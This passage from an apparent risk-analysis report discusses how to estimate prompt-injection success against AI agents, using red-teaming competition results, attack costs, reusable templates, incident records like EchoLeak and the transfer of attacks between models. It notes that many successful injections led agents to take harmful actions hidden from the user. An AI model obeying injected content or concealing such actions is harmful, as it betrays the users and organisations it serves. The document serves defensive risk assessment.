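Good figures for how much effort an attacker needs per success are hard to find. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They left more efficient versions of their attacks to future work.

The competitions' prize money doesn't measure what an attack costs. The first had a pool of $171,800, or about $2.80 per success, and the second had $40,000, or about $4.60. If the 464 participants in the second competition each spent 20 hours on it, and their time was worth $50 an hour, the labor alone came to about $54 per success. The participants also attacked models that the organizers provided, and nobody was trying to catch them.

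The number of attempts per success is more useful for ranking. In the second competition, it was about 200 for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An analyst could reasonably conclude that Opus 4.5 takes more effort to attack, even without knowing what an attempt costs. Automated attacks need a different scale. Nasr and colleagues mention an older method that makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short string. At a tenth of a cent per query, that would cost $256.

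Attacks may then take much less effort, because attackers can reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that, with only small changes each time, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

### Incidents without a denominator

Tests measure how often an attack works if someone tries it. To estimate how often attacks will happen, an analyst would need records from real use.

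Analysts can use incident records to find branches missing from an attack tree. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that Chhabra and colleagues date to mid-2025, worked without a click, so an analyst whose tree required one would have to add a branch. MITRE's collection of cases, part of its ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, can also reveal missing branches. For example, two of its early OpenClaw cases involved routes that don't go through the model.

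Incident records like these don't give a frequency. The public vulnerability entry for EchoLeak records that the flaw existed, but not how many attackers tried to use it or how many companies were exposed. Suppose a catalogue lists ten thefts by injection in a year. That's one theft per 1,000 agents if 10,000 agents were exposed, but one per million if ten million were.

The count of ten is also uncertain, because a catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. In the competition, about a quarter to a half of the harmful actions, depending on the model, came with an answer that gave the user no sign of them. Participants were trying to hide the actions, so the share may be lower in real attacks, but a count of reported thefts is still likely to be too low.

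The promptware kill chain analysis has the same limitation, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases. Of their 21 recent cases, 15 (71%) were long attacks, but the sample leaves out injections that the model ignored, so 71% is not the probability that an injection leads to a long attack. The cases are still good evidence that such chains can work.

The missing exposure figures can matter more than the success rate. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside items a day, and each hostile item succeeds 0.5% of the time. The owner should expect a successful attack about once every five or six years if one item in 10,000 is hostile, but 18 a year if one in 100 is. Not knowing the share of hostile items therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 100 in this example, compared with a factor of 17 between the best and worst models in the competition.

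Companies that run agents for many customers could better estimate how often agents encounter injections and how often they act on them. They could count the items their agents read, have people inspect a random sample for injections, and check what the agents did after reading the hostile ones. The random sample is important because a filter's alarms would leave out the injections it missed.

### When a measured rate carries over

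A success rate belongs to the conditions of the test, and changing even one of them can move it a long way:

| What changed | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Model version | 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for Gemini 3 Pro, with the same stored attacks |
| Reasoning before answering | 30% for Kimi K2 with it and 35% without |
| Type of interface | 0% for Opus 4.6 in coding and 17.8% on the first try in a graphical interface |
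| What the attacker knew | 48% for GPT-4o when the injection used the right names for the user and model, and 23% when it got the user's name wrong |

To copy a measured rate onto a leaf, an analyst would need a test that used the same model version, settings and safeguards, and similar tools and user tasks. The test attacker should control the same kind of content, know as much about the agent and get as many attempts as the attacker modeled in the tree. The test attacker should also adapt the attacks to the defenses. The test should use the same definition of success as the leaf.

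Some findings generalize better than the attack rates. The ranking of the models stayed largely stable during the follow-up competition, which supports using the results to rank models for similar jobs. Attacks also transferred from robust models to weaker ones. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same one-way pattern.

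An owner could therefore start by trying attacks that have beaten a robust model. If they work, the leaf is clearly open. If they fail, the owner has learned much less, because someone may still write an attack for this particular agent.

A small local test can also show whether a published rate is plausible. Suppose the published rate is 3% and the owner runs 100 comparable, independent attacks. If 15 succeed, the published rate is almost certainly too low for this agent. If two succeed, the result is consistent with 3%, but also with any rate from about 0.2% to 7%. Narrowing that range to between 2% and 4% would take about 1,100 attacks.
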